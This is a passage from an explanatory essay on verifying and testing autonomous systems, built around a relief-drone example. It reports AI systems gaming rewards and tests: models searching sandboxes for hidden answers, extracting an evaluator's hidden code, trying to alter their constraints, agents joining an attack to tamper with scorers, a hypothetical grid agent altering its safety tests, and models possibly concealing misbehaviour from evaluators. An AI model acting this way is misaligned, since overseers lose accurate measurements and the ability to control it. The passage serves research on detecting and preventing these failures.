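| Statistical bound from sampled runs | A parcel hits someone on fewer than 1% of flights, with 95% confidence | The test flights were independent and resembled the real ones |
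| Monitor during operation | A separate device blocks any release while it detects a person below | The device works, and keeping the parcel is safe |
| Reviewable argument with evidence | Reviewers examined the reasons for thinking the drones safe and accepted them | The reviewers could tell what was missing |

This ranking holds only if the assumptions are true. For example, a proof about a model that omits wind may be weaker evidence than 300 real flights on windy days.

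### Following every path through a model

A model checker is a program that explores everything a system could do, using a simplified description (the model) in which the system is always in one of a limited number of states. From the starting state, the checker follows every event that could happen next, and continues until it finds no new states. If no path breaks the requirement, the team has a proof that the whole model meets it. Otherwise, the checker outputs a path that breaks it, known as a counterexample.

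Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate this with their care robot, which also helps its user cook pasta. Its rule about falls allows four minutes for the call to emergency support, unless the user refuses. Engineers draw the robot's design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and software compares the design with the rules. In the example, the engineers have accidentally made the robot put its current task before an emergency, and the checker returns this counterexample:

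| Event | Minutes since the fall |
|---|---|
| It is mealtime, the user is free, and the robot tells her it is time to eat | Before the fall |
| The robot starts fetching ingredients | Before the fall |
| The robot detects the user on the floor | 0 |
| The robot abandons the ingredients | 3 |
| The user assents, and the robot calls emergency support | 5 |

The call comes a minute too late. The path also shows that the robot spent three minutes on the ingredients and two more before calling. If it had dropped the ingredients at once and the other steps had taken just as long, it would have called at minute two. Testers could easily have missed the fault, because a robot that was idle when the user fell would have called in time.

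Once a design passes, other tools can turn the diagram into code for the robot. But the proof covers only what happens after the robot detects the fall. If the user falls behind the sofa and the camera misses her, the triggering event never occurs in the model, so the robot can do nothing and still satisfy the rule.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that nobody can model the real world precisely, so they verify a system's decisions and leave the effects of those decisions to other methods. Engineers test the hardware in real surroundings, and analyse the steering and speed control with mathematics and simulation. A model checker runs the actual program that makes the high-level choices through all its possible executions. This is feasible because such choices usually depend on a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery has fallen below a threshold,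 rather than on exact sensor readings.

The resulting proof shows that the program never chooses an option that is unsafe according to its stored information. If a drone with such a proof still dropped a parcel on someone, investigators would know to check the camera or the release mechanism before the decision rules. The proof would not have prevented the accident, but it would help investigators prevent another.

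### Three hundred flights without a violation

Where a team cannot prove a property, it can test for it. Suppose each flight has the same unknown chance p of a violation, such as releasing a parcel over a person. The chance of n flights in a row without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the drones complete 300 independent flights without a violation. If the violation rate p were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and it would be lower for any higher p. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n independent runs without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

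A rate just under 1% would still mean four or five violations over the 450 deliveries of plan B. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 flights without a violation. Most teams could not fly that many, so they use simulators, and the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

A single violation among the 300 flights would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the engineers then fixed the fault, they could not keep the other 299 flights as evidence, because those flights tested different software. They also could not repeat the whole batch until one had no violations, because even with a true violation rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 20 batches would have none.

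The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 270 of the flights were over North and 30 over South, the team would have good evidence about North, but the 30 flights would support a bound no lower than about 10% for South. If those 30 all took place on one calm afternoon, they might reveal little more about South in a storm than a single flight would.

### Stepping in during the flight

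Engineers can also check a system's actions while it operates. A common arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable but unverified component normally controls the system, and a decision module switches control to a simpler, verified component whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe range. This lets engineers use a component they cannot fully analyse, provided that the decision module works and the simpler component is safe.

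The monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough for the fallback to work. If the fallback is to fly home, the monitor has to switch while the drone still has enough battery for the trip.

A monitor that can only block actions also has limited use. Calinescu and colleagues turn the care robot's rules into "guardrails" separate from its main software, so the team can change them without retraining the robot. A guardrail can stop a forbidden call, but to prevent the late call in the counterexample, it would have to place the call itself. Designers must also decide how often a monitor refreshes its information. A robot's sensors update many times a second, whereas a user's consent might stand for days or weeks.

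A monitor adds little if it fails in the same situations as the component it watches. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, point out that a learned model can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, so its confidence can't be used as the check. They report that aviation guidance and spacecraft research both place learned components behind independently designed monitors. The argument for independence is sound, although their sources range from research papers to regulators' concept papers, and they are describing their own company's product, which follows the same pattern.

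Monitors can also show where earlier checks were too optimistic. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as choosing a good place to grip and avoiding collisions, and checked them before and during operation. The monitors could detect faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. Tests on a physical arm also showed that hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

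### Arguments that outsiders can examine

A regulator deciding whether to let the drones fly needs to know how the evidence fits together. Engineers set this out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, which puts the main claim at the top and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. For the drones, the main claim "the fleet does not injure people on the ground" might be divided into claims about the release software, the person detector and the flight home. The model checker's proof would support the claim about the release software, and the 300 flights would support the claim about the person detector.

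Farrell and colleagues describe this kind of work for drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS. They listed hazards, such as hitting a wall or causing an explosion, and derived safety requirements from them. They focused on showing that a drone that loses its signal can retrace its path and land safely.

A safety case only opens the reasoning to challenge, so it protects people only if someone challenges it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. Reviewers also need to know that the evidence applies to the system they are reviewing. A relief agency that buys drones with a proof that they meet their specification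 should ask whether the proof covers the software version it has received.

### Two translations of a farmer's request

Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, built a system for farm robots in which language models write both the mission plan and the formal specification for checking it. The user types a request such as "Plant 40 plants in one row, one yard apart", and the system then takes three steps:

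1. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 turns the request into a plan, while another turns it into a temporal logic formula. The system compares only the number of tasks each has found, because the researchers saw that sharing more made the copies influence each other.
2. A program called Spot generates example missions that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5, a model from a different company, judges whether they match the request. If it rejects them, the system asks for a new formula.
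3. A model checker called SPIN tests whether every possible run of the plan satisfies the formula. If any run doesn't, the system asks for a new plan.

The system may retry up to ten times per mission. The researchers tested 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 trials succeeded. Explicit requests succeeded in 24 of 25 trials. Vaguer requests, which might say "low" instead of "less than 30°C", succeeded in 19 of 25. Requests from real farmers succeeded in all 20, but the researchers had selected these requests from about 50 to suit the robot's abilities, and none contained an "if".

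The checks found 16 conflicts, and the system resolved ten of them without help. One request was for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two taken between them. GPT-5 rejected the first formula's interpretation, and Claude then corrected it.

But SPIN cannot catch an error that both translations share, because a plan can satisfy a formula that contains the same mistake. The same model produces both translations from the same words, so it may well misinterpret them the same way twice. Only GPT-5 could then catch the error, and it is given only a sample of the missions the formula allows. Using a different company's model probably helps, but even people working separately make some of the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written independently,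 and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Zuzuárregui and Carpin do not report how many incorrect missions passed every check, so the size of the problem is unknown.

An error in the request is even harder to catch. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, yet a mission with a 300-foot row passed in all five attempts without conflict. Zuzuárregui and Carpin acknowledge that such a command could send the robot somewhere dangerous and call for constraints that apply to every mission. For example, a person could write "stay inside the field until the job is done" once, and SPIN could check every plan against it, as long as the model of the plan included the robot's position.

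### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed using proof to control much more powerful systems. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It might say that an action may raise the chance of a death by at most one in a million, compared with doing nothing.
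- A verifier supplies a certificate, which is a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, in a form others can check.

Finding a certificate may be very hard even when checking it is easy. A team can therefore let an untrusted AI search for the certificate and trust only the small program that checks it.

A simple certificate can show that a drone will always be able to fly home. Let d be its distance from base in kilometres and c its remaining charge as a percentage, and suppose each kilometre uses 2% of the battery. Define

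B = 2d − c

The drone can get home as long as B is zero or less. Suppose a monitor lets it fly a kilometre further out only if c is at least 2d + 4. At the start, d is 0 and c is 100, so B is −100. Flying a kilometre out adds 1 to d and takes 2 from c. This raises B by 4, but the monitor's rule keeps it at zero or less. Flying a kilometre towards home leaves B unchanged. If the drone makes no other moves, B never rises above zero, whatever software chooses the route.

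The certificate depends on the assumption that the drone uses no more than 2% of its charge per kilometre. The monitor allows a drone to go 25 km out, where it has 50% of its charge left. If a headwind on the way back raises consumption to 3% per kilometre, the drone will come down more than 8 km from base, even though the proof is correct for the model.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

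Critics of the proposal object that few things outside engineering are as simple as a battery. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which software could derive the effects of any action, and the starting conditions would also be hard to measure accurately enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that one such idea would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Harm to people is even harder to predict, because engineers can calculate the force of a falling parcel but not whether a hungry crowd will rush towards it.

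Supporters can reply that an incomplete model can still be useful if its assumptions are cautious. If the engineers assume that flying a kilometre could use 2% to 5% of the battery, the certificate can cover every wind that keeps battery use within that range. But the drones could then fly only 10 km from the base instead of 25, so if South is 12 km away, the fleet would have to abandon it to keep the guarantee.

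In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme based on the proposal, Nora Ammann would allow for uncertainties that nobody can assign a probability to. She also wants monitors that compare observations with the world model during operation. If such a monitor detected a battery draining at 3% per kilometre soon enough, it could turn the drone round, but it would help less with a harm that gives no warning.

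Another reply is that engineers have rarely used formal methods because proofs take so much work, and that AI will greatly reduce that work. This is plausible for the proofs themselves but less convincing for the world model, because engineers would still have to observe crowds to learn how they behave.

Verification also has a theoretical limit. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Engineers can work around this by deploying only systems they manage to verify, though they will sometimes reject a safe one.

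### What has happened since 2024

Ammann's programme, set up by Dalrymple and funded by the UK research agency ARIA, originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA (2025) cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand because it expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without its help. Ammann reports that £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

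ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is starting with cybersecurity. Its page describes eight projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. seL4, the core of an operating system, is a good precedent. It withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems that used it, including a crewed helicopter. But proving about 8,700 lines of code correct took roughly 20 person-years, and Ammann notes that the effort has grown steeply with the size of the system.

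Software is also where the critics' objection is weakest, because a formal model can match a program far more closely than it can match a flood. Hatfield-Dodds himself welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, although he doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that anyone can model human harm.

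### What learned components still prevent

Neural networks remain the hardest parts of a system to verify. Ammann accepts that it "may not be tractable" to prove directly that a network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. Even a network of 300 simple units, each of which can be on or off, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but they still struggle as networks grow. Ammann proposes instead to train a second network to act as the certificate, as B did for the battery. Checking the certificate should be much easier than finding it, but the checker still has to cover every relevant state of the system.

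Systems that rely on cameras are hard even to specify, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a person. Researchers can prove narrower properties, for example that a slight change in brightness would not alter a network's output for one particular photograph. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose engineers verified properties of the networks that interpret its sonar and parts of the surrounding control system. Farrell and colleagues still consider the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

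The drones' engineers could therefore prove that the release software responds correctly to the camera's signal and that the battery rule works within the assumed winds. They would have to rely on test flights and a monitor to check the person detector. If nobody in the tests was lying under a grey blanket, the 300 clean flights are no evidence that the detector would recognise someone who was. A monitor that used the same camera might miss that person too, so a heat sensor would be better, provided the engineers also test it on people under blankets.

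## Testing whether the objective survives strong optimisation

A drone fleet can pass every check against its specification and still fail its mission. Suppose the drones earn a point for each recorded delivery, and their software records a delivery whenever a hatch opens over a drop point. Plans with more recorded deliveries also get medicine to more people, among the plans a human dispatcher would consider. But a drone carrying nothing could hover over a deserted drop point and open its hatch fifty times. It would earn fifty points without endangering anyone, and still have enough charge to fly home.

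The harder the planning software searches, the more likely it is to find this trick. Suppose one plan in 10,000 uses it. If the software compares ten randomly chosen plans, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the trick. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is close to certainty. Plans that use the trick outscore all plans that don't, so the software will pick one as soon as it finds one. Engineers who tested only a few dozen plans would probably have found nothing wrong with the objective.

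The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and the goal behind it. The drone examples are invented.

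| Kind | What goes wrong | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors | The best-looking route owes part of its score to a wind forecast that was too kind |
| Extremal | The search reaches plans so unusual that the old pattern no longer holds | Shorter stops allow more deliveries, until drones release parcels at full speed and the vials break |
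| Causal | Raising the measure does not raise the goal, because something else caused both | Confirmations used to rise with deliveries, so the fleet sends reminders to confirm, which treat nobody |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A trader learns that requests attract parcels and registers 30 invented patients |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, because statistics can correct for it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since behaviour changes sharply in ways that data from ordinary plans don't reveal. The empty hatch is an extremal failure if the software finds it by chance. If the system can work out how the recorder operates and acts to fool it, the failure is adversarial, with the system itself as the adversary.

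### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional kind has a simple mathematical form. Measure each plan against the average plan, and let its score be

score = V + ε

where V is the plan's true value and ε is the error. Suppose that V and ε are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ². For normal variables, the expected true value of a plan with score s is s times the share of the score's variance that comes from V:

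E[V | score = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(ε)) = s × σ² / 2σ² = s/2

So the expected true value of a selected plan is half its score. This also follows from symmetry, without the formula. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of their sum.

Suppose V and ε each have a standard deviation of 10 patients. The best of ten plans will then score about 22 patients above average and deliver about 11. The best of 1,000 will score about 46 and deliver 23, and the best of a million will score about 69 and deliver 34. Searching harder widens the gap between score and result, but on average it always increases the number of patients served. If the coordinator halves every prediction, she will know roughly what to expect. Halving doesn't change which plan comes first, but a correction would change the order if some plans had noisier scores than others, such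 as those that cross South's unpredictable winds.

This reassuring result depends critically on how often very large errors occur, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising too far is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous, so a very high score is still evidence of high true value. The empty hatch is a rare but enormous error, and once the search is wide enough to include it, the top score shows only that the software has found it. This error also isn't independent of the true value, because a drone that hovers all afternoon delivers nothing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that doesn't assume independence.

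### Sudden failures as agents improved

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) how abruptly an objective can fail under stronger optimisation. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They then made the learning agents more capable, for example by giving them larger networks or training them for longer. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

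In one traffic task, the true goal was short journeys, but the flawed reward was high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto a busy highway. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the highway. Average speed went up, but the car on the ramp never arrived. Pan and colleagues called such shifts phase transitions. Testing only the small networks would have shown both measures improving together and given no reason to expect the change.

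*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained against a learned reward, with a second model scoring their outputs in place of human judges. As training continued, the second model's scores for those outputs first rose and then fell, along a fairly predictable curve. The paper warned that these curves might not hold once models could manipulate the learned reward, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

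### Frontier models and their scorers

Current models can raise their score without doing what the score was meant to reward, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks with tools and counted how often they exploited a flaw in the setup. The rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, treats this difference as suggestive evidence about the effect of such training, which seems right because the comparison covers only one model family. A rate of 0% shows only that a model did not exploit the flaws in this benchmark.

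Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tried to remove the flaws by cutting off the network and deleting the later versions of the code that contained the solutions. He ran nine coding models three times each on 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's version history, then the raw storage underneath it, then the rest of the disk. These searches clustered on the hardest tasks.

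Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but he tested finished models and did not compare training methods. His definition is also broad, because the category he rates most severe includes listing installed packages, which engineers often do for ordinary reasons. The study still gives good reason to think that closing a loophole doesn't remove a model's tendency to look for one.

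Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating attempts.

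| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust and notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

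METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

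### A theorem about catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking did little harm, and engineers could usually fix the objective afterwards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when a flawed objective would be disastrous. Its hypothetical example is a very capable coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid comes close to a catastrophic blackout. An agent that did nothing or acted at random would have left the grid much as it was.

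The theorem generalises this contrast. It makes five main assumptions:

- The designers fix the objective before the system learns about its surroundings.
- The objective judges only outcomes, and not the actions that lead to them. Philosophers call such an objective consequentialist.
- The system then knows its surroundings completely and finds the exact maximum.
- Ignorant behaviour is fairly harmless, but maximising an arbitrary objective is very bad.
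- Knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other outcome, or about which outcomes the system can bring about.

Under these assumptions, the system can perform above a chosen safety threshold on average only if the written objective contains enough information about what the designers want. The minimum, in bits, is

information ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/v) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v))]

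Here t is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best possible outcome is 1, and v is roughly what the designers would get if the system maximised an arbitrary objective. A capable system would have some chance of bringing about any single outcome if it tried, and p is the highest such chance across all outcomes.

The term in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p accounts for the chance that the chosen outcome is impossible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible, the designers need to list about a thousand safe outcomes to expect one that the system can achieve.

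With t = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the bracket comes to about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the designers' wishes. A choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a coordinator who made a choice every ten seconds would need about 270 days of nonstop work. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

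How far this applies to real objectives depends mostly on the last assumption. People's preferences follow patterns. Someone who objects to a parcel hitting a child on Monday will also object on Tuesday, so nobody has to ask her again. Marklund and colleagues allow for this in a second theorem by sorting outcomes into categories of equal value. In this version, p is the chance of achieving some outcome in a category. They argue that p would still be tiny, but they assume that a system can achieve either every outcome in a category or none.

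That seems doubtful for the drones. No fleet could reproduce one exact record of a good day, down to each gust of wind, but it could usually achieve some good day. If it achieved one nine times in ten, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than three. The theorem would then give no reason to think the objective dangerous, though such a low minimum wouldn't make it safe.

The paper's abstract applies the results to any objective that modern AI companies produce, but its conclusion includes the caveat that companies usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it unchanged, so the deployed system isn't explicitly maximising anything. The paper also defines catastrophe broadly, since the threshold may be as high as the value of leaving things alone. The theorem is most useful for showing why fixing failures one at a time may never be enough, because designers can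 correct any failure they have identified but cannot list them all in advance.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A system need not take its reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward that designers wrote as evidence about the one they had in mind. They assume that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they tested. By Bayes' rule,

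P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is high when following the written reward would have worked well in those tests.

Suppose the engineers tested the drones over dry fields and wrote the reward as "1 point for each parcel at a drop point". During the flood, some drop points are under water. A parcel dropped there might be worth 1 point to the engineers, or −1 because the water ruins scarce medicine. No test involved water, so they would have written the same reward in either case, and it is no evidence for either value. A drone that follows the reward literally drops the parcel in the water, while one that uses this method and guards against the worse possibility flies on to a dry drop point.

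Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrated the method in small simulated worlds. The designers' reward covered grass and dirt but not lava, which appeared only later. Robots that followed the reward as written crossed the lava, while those that inferred the designers' intent and planned cautiously mostly avoided it.

The method takes a lot of computation, because the software has to work out what the designers would have written for each possible true reward. It also tends to be too cautious. Almost everything in a flood differs from a dry test field, so a drone that avoids whatever is new might never take off. The drone could ask the coordinator instead, as long as she has time to answer. Marklund and colleagues see promise in systems that keep learning what people want during operation. Their theorem doesn't cover such systems, and they leave open when this continued learning would prevent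 a catastrophe.

### Limiting the search

A team can also stop the system from searching for the very best score. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, about a system that chooses its behaviour to maximise

λ × expected score − distance from ordinary behaviour

The number λ sets how hard the system optimises. If some of the equally promising ignorant policies turn out better than others, then some objective and some λ above zero will do better than ignorant behaviour, however little information the designers can convey. The proof doesn't show how to find that λ in practice.

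In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a version with an easier guarantee. It draws from ordinary plans, such as those a human dispatcher might make, and picks at random from the best-scoring 1%. Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 uses the empty hatch. All such plans are in the top 1%, where they make up one plan in 100, so the quantilizer has a 1% chance of picking one. A planner that takes the highest-scoring plan from a large enough sample picks one almost every time.

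Companies commonly use such limits when they train language models. They penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, or stop training early. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) showed that such a penalty reduced reward hacking in four settings, including language-model training. The penalty worked better when it compared the situations a system reached rather than only its actions.

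But the system also gives up the best legitimate plans along with the tricks. Small risks also add up. Over 100 independent decisions, a quantilizer with a 1% risk each time has a 63% chance of using the empty hatch at least once. The ordinary plans must also be good. If dispatchers have always neglected South, plans that resemble theirs will neglect it too.

### Adding constraints

The obvious fix for the empty hatch is to count each parcel only once. This rule is easy to add, and an assessor can easily check it. But the software may then fill the day with parcels for the drop point nearest the base, and a rule against that may lead it to exploit another loophole.

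Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained part of this pattern in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They considered a world with limited resources and an objective that includes only some of the things people value. Under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising this objective will drive overall value as low as possible, because it takes resources from whatever the objective leaves out. If the objective omits the insulin's temperature, the fleet will cut cooling whenever that saves a little battery power. A temperature limit would prevent this, but only if the designers thought to include one.

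The system must also be unable to change its constraints. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 to change the constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions of a task. In Gui's study, the limits were outside the models' control, and none of the attempts to get past the sandbox succeeded. For the drones, this would mean running the delivery counter separately from the planning software and preventing that software from writing to the counter's records.

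Each constraint also rules out some plans that people would have liked. If a parcel counts as delivered only when a nurse signs for it, the fleet can't get credit for opening an empty hatch, but it also gets none for delivering to a village without a nurse.

### Attacking the objective before launch

Since nobody can list every failure in advance, a team can have people and software search for them. One method is to set a task that can't be completed without cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2026) uses tests that contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions. The drones' engineers could simulate a day on which the fleet has no parcels. Any score above zero would expose a fault, and the simulation would immediately reveal the empty hatch.

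Learned scorers need their own adversarial tests. If a language model judges from photographs and messages whether a parcel arrived, its errors become part of the objective. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reviews research in which people raised scores from language-model judges by changing the order of the answers or adding phrases that imitate a consensus. In one case, trivial models earned high scores with structured nonsense.

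Attackers find faults only where they look, and a simulator may leave out the conditions that cause real faults. If the simulated hatch always holds a parcel, the search will never find a trick that relies on an empty hatch. Building a good simulator and paying people to attack the objective may cost more than writing the objective did.

### A test procedure for the drones

The relief team could combine these methods in six steps:

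1. **Compare rankings.** The coordinator ranks about 20 invented plans, including some terrible ones that score well, and the engineers calculate the trajectory alignment coefficient between her ranking and the objective's. When Muslimani and colleagues gave the coefficient to 11 practitioners who were choosing between ready-made rewards, it raised their rate of picking one that led to good behaviour by 41%.
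2. **Set an impossible task.** The engineers run the day without parcels and look for any score above zero.
3. **Search harder in stages.** They let the software compare ten plans, then 1,000, then 100,000, and check the best plan each time against a measure that it never optimises, such as a simulated count of patients with usable medicine. They repeat this with a different search method, because a reward can happen to suit one method only.
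4. **Pay for failures.** People outside the team earn a bonus for plans that score well and that the coordinator rejects. Software can help by searching for the widest gap between the score and the independent measure.
5. **Fix and repeat.** After each repair, the engineers start again, since the repaired objective may have a new maximum.
6. **Launch with a limited search.** The fleet begins with plans close to a dispatcher's, and the team allows a wider search only after the independent measure has held up in real flights.

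The third step might produce results like these, with invented numbers:

| Plans compared | Deliveries recorded by the best plan | Patients with usable medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 431 | 425 |
| 1,000 | 452 | 441 |
| 100,000 | 1,380 | 96 |

In the first two rows, the score slightly exceeds the true result, which is ordinary luck. In the third, the score has tripled while the number of patients has fallen sharply. Even without the second measure, a sudden jump in the score is a warning, particularly if the score exceeds what the fleet could physically carry. A best plan that looks nothing like a dispatcher's is also a warning, but it may just be clever, so the engineers should find out how it works before they reject it. If the software reads or changes the scoring records, they should stop the test.

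The team's report should also let outsiders judge the result. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends stating how many independent runs the testers made, whether the system could inspect the tests or the scoring code, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

A clean test result is harder to interpret when the system can recognise that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, and considered it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was open enough to detect. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. The drones' route planner is too simple to do this, but a language-model agent in charge of the fleet might be able to. With such an agent, the engineers would need to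 keep the independent count of patients running throughout the flood, not only during the tests.

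## Keeping what cannot be written as a formula

A count of patients with usable medicine would expose the empty hatch, but it would not show how people got their parcels. Suppose a drone drops 30 parcels in a muddy field, and 30 frightened people push one another aside to find their own. Everyone gets the right medicine, so the count is perfect, but the residents could fairly complain that the relief team had not respected their dignity. To prevent this with a rule, the engineers would have to define dignity in terms of things a drone can detect.

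### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call dignity a thick concept. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in 1985, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists treachery, brutality and courage as his examples. Someone who calls an act brutal condemns it and also describes it, since a gentle act can't be brutal. "Wrong" is a thin concept because it condemns an act without describing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams seems to have taken the label from Gilbert Ryle's "thick description". In Ryle's example, a thin description of a boy is that his eyelid moved and a thick one is that he winked, and the drones' cameras provide only the thin kind.

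If people could separate the description in a thick concept from the judgement, engineers could turn the description into a formula. The philosopher John McDowell doubted that the two can always be separated. He argued that someone who doesn't share the concern behind a word may be unable to predict how others will apply it to new cases. For example, an outsider might learn that scrambling in the mud is undignified and queueing is not, and then approve of a queue in which a volunteer shouts out each person's name and medicine. Someone who understands why dignity matters would see the problem at once, although shouting looks nothing like scrambling. Other philosophers reply that some very complicated description might still match the word's use exactly, but even then an engineer would have to find it.

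Ordinary descriptive words cause trouble too. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they are clear in familiar cases and uncertain at the edges. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that legislators can't settle every case in advance because they don't know what situations will arise and haven't decided what they want in situations they have never considered. The people who banned vehicles had chosen quiet over driving, but they had not compared quiet with a child's fun, so somebody has to make a new decision when the toy car appears. The coordinator was in the same position when she first had to choose between plans A and B.

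### What a threshold leaves out

Suppose the engineers define a district as abandoned when fewer than 125 of its 500 patients receive medicine. A storm grounds the fleet after 100 deliveries to South, but the coordinator radios the district every hour and resumes flights as soon as the wind drops. She has abandoned South under this definition, though few people there would say so. If she instead stopped after 130 deliveries because South's mayor had criticised her, she would not have abandoned the district under the definition, but its residents would have good reason to feel abandoned. The two cases differ in her reasons and her contact with the district, which the definition leaves out because it counts only the patients who receive medicine.

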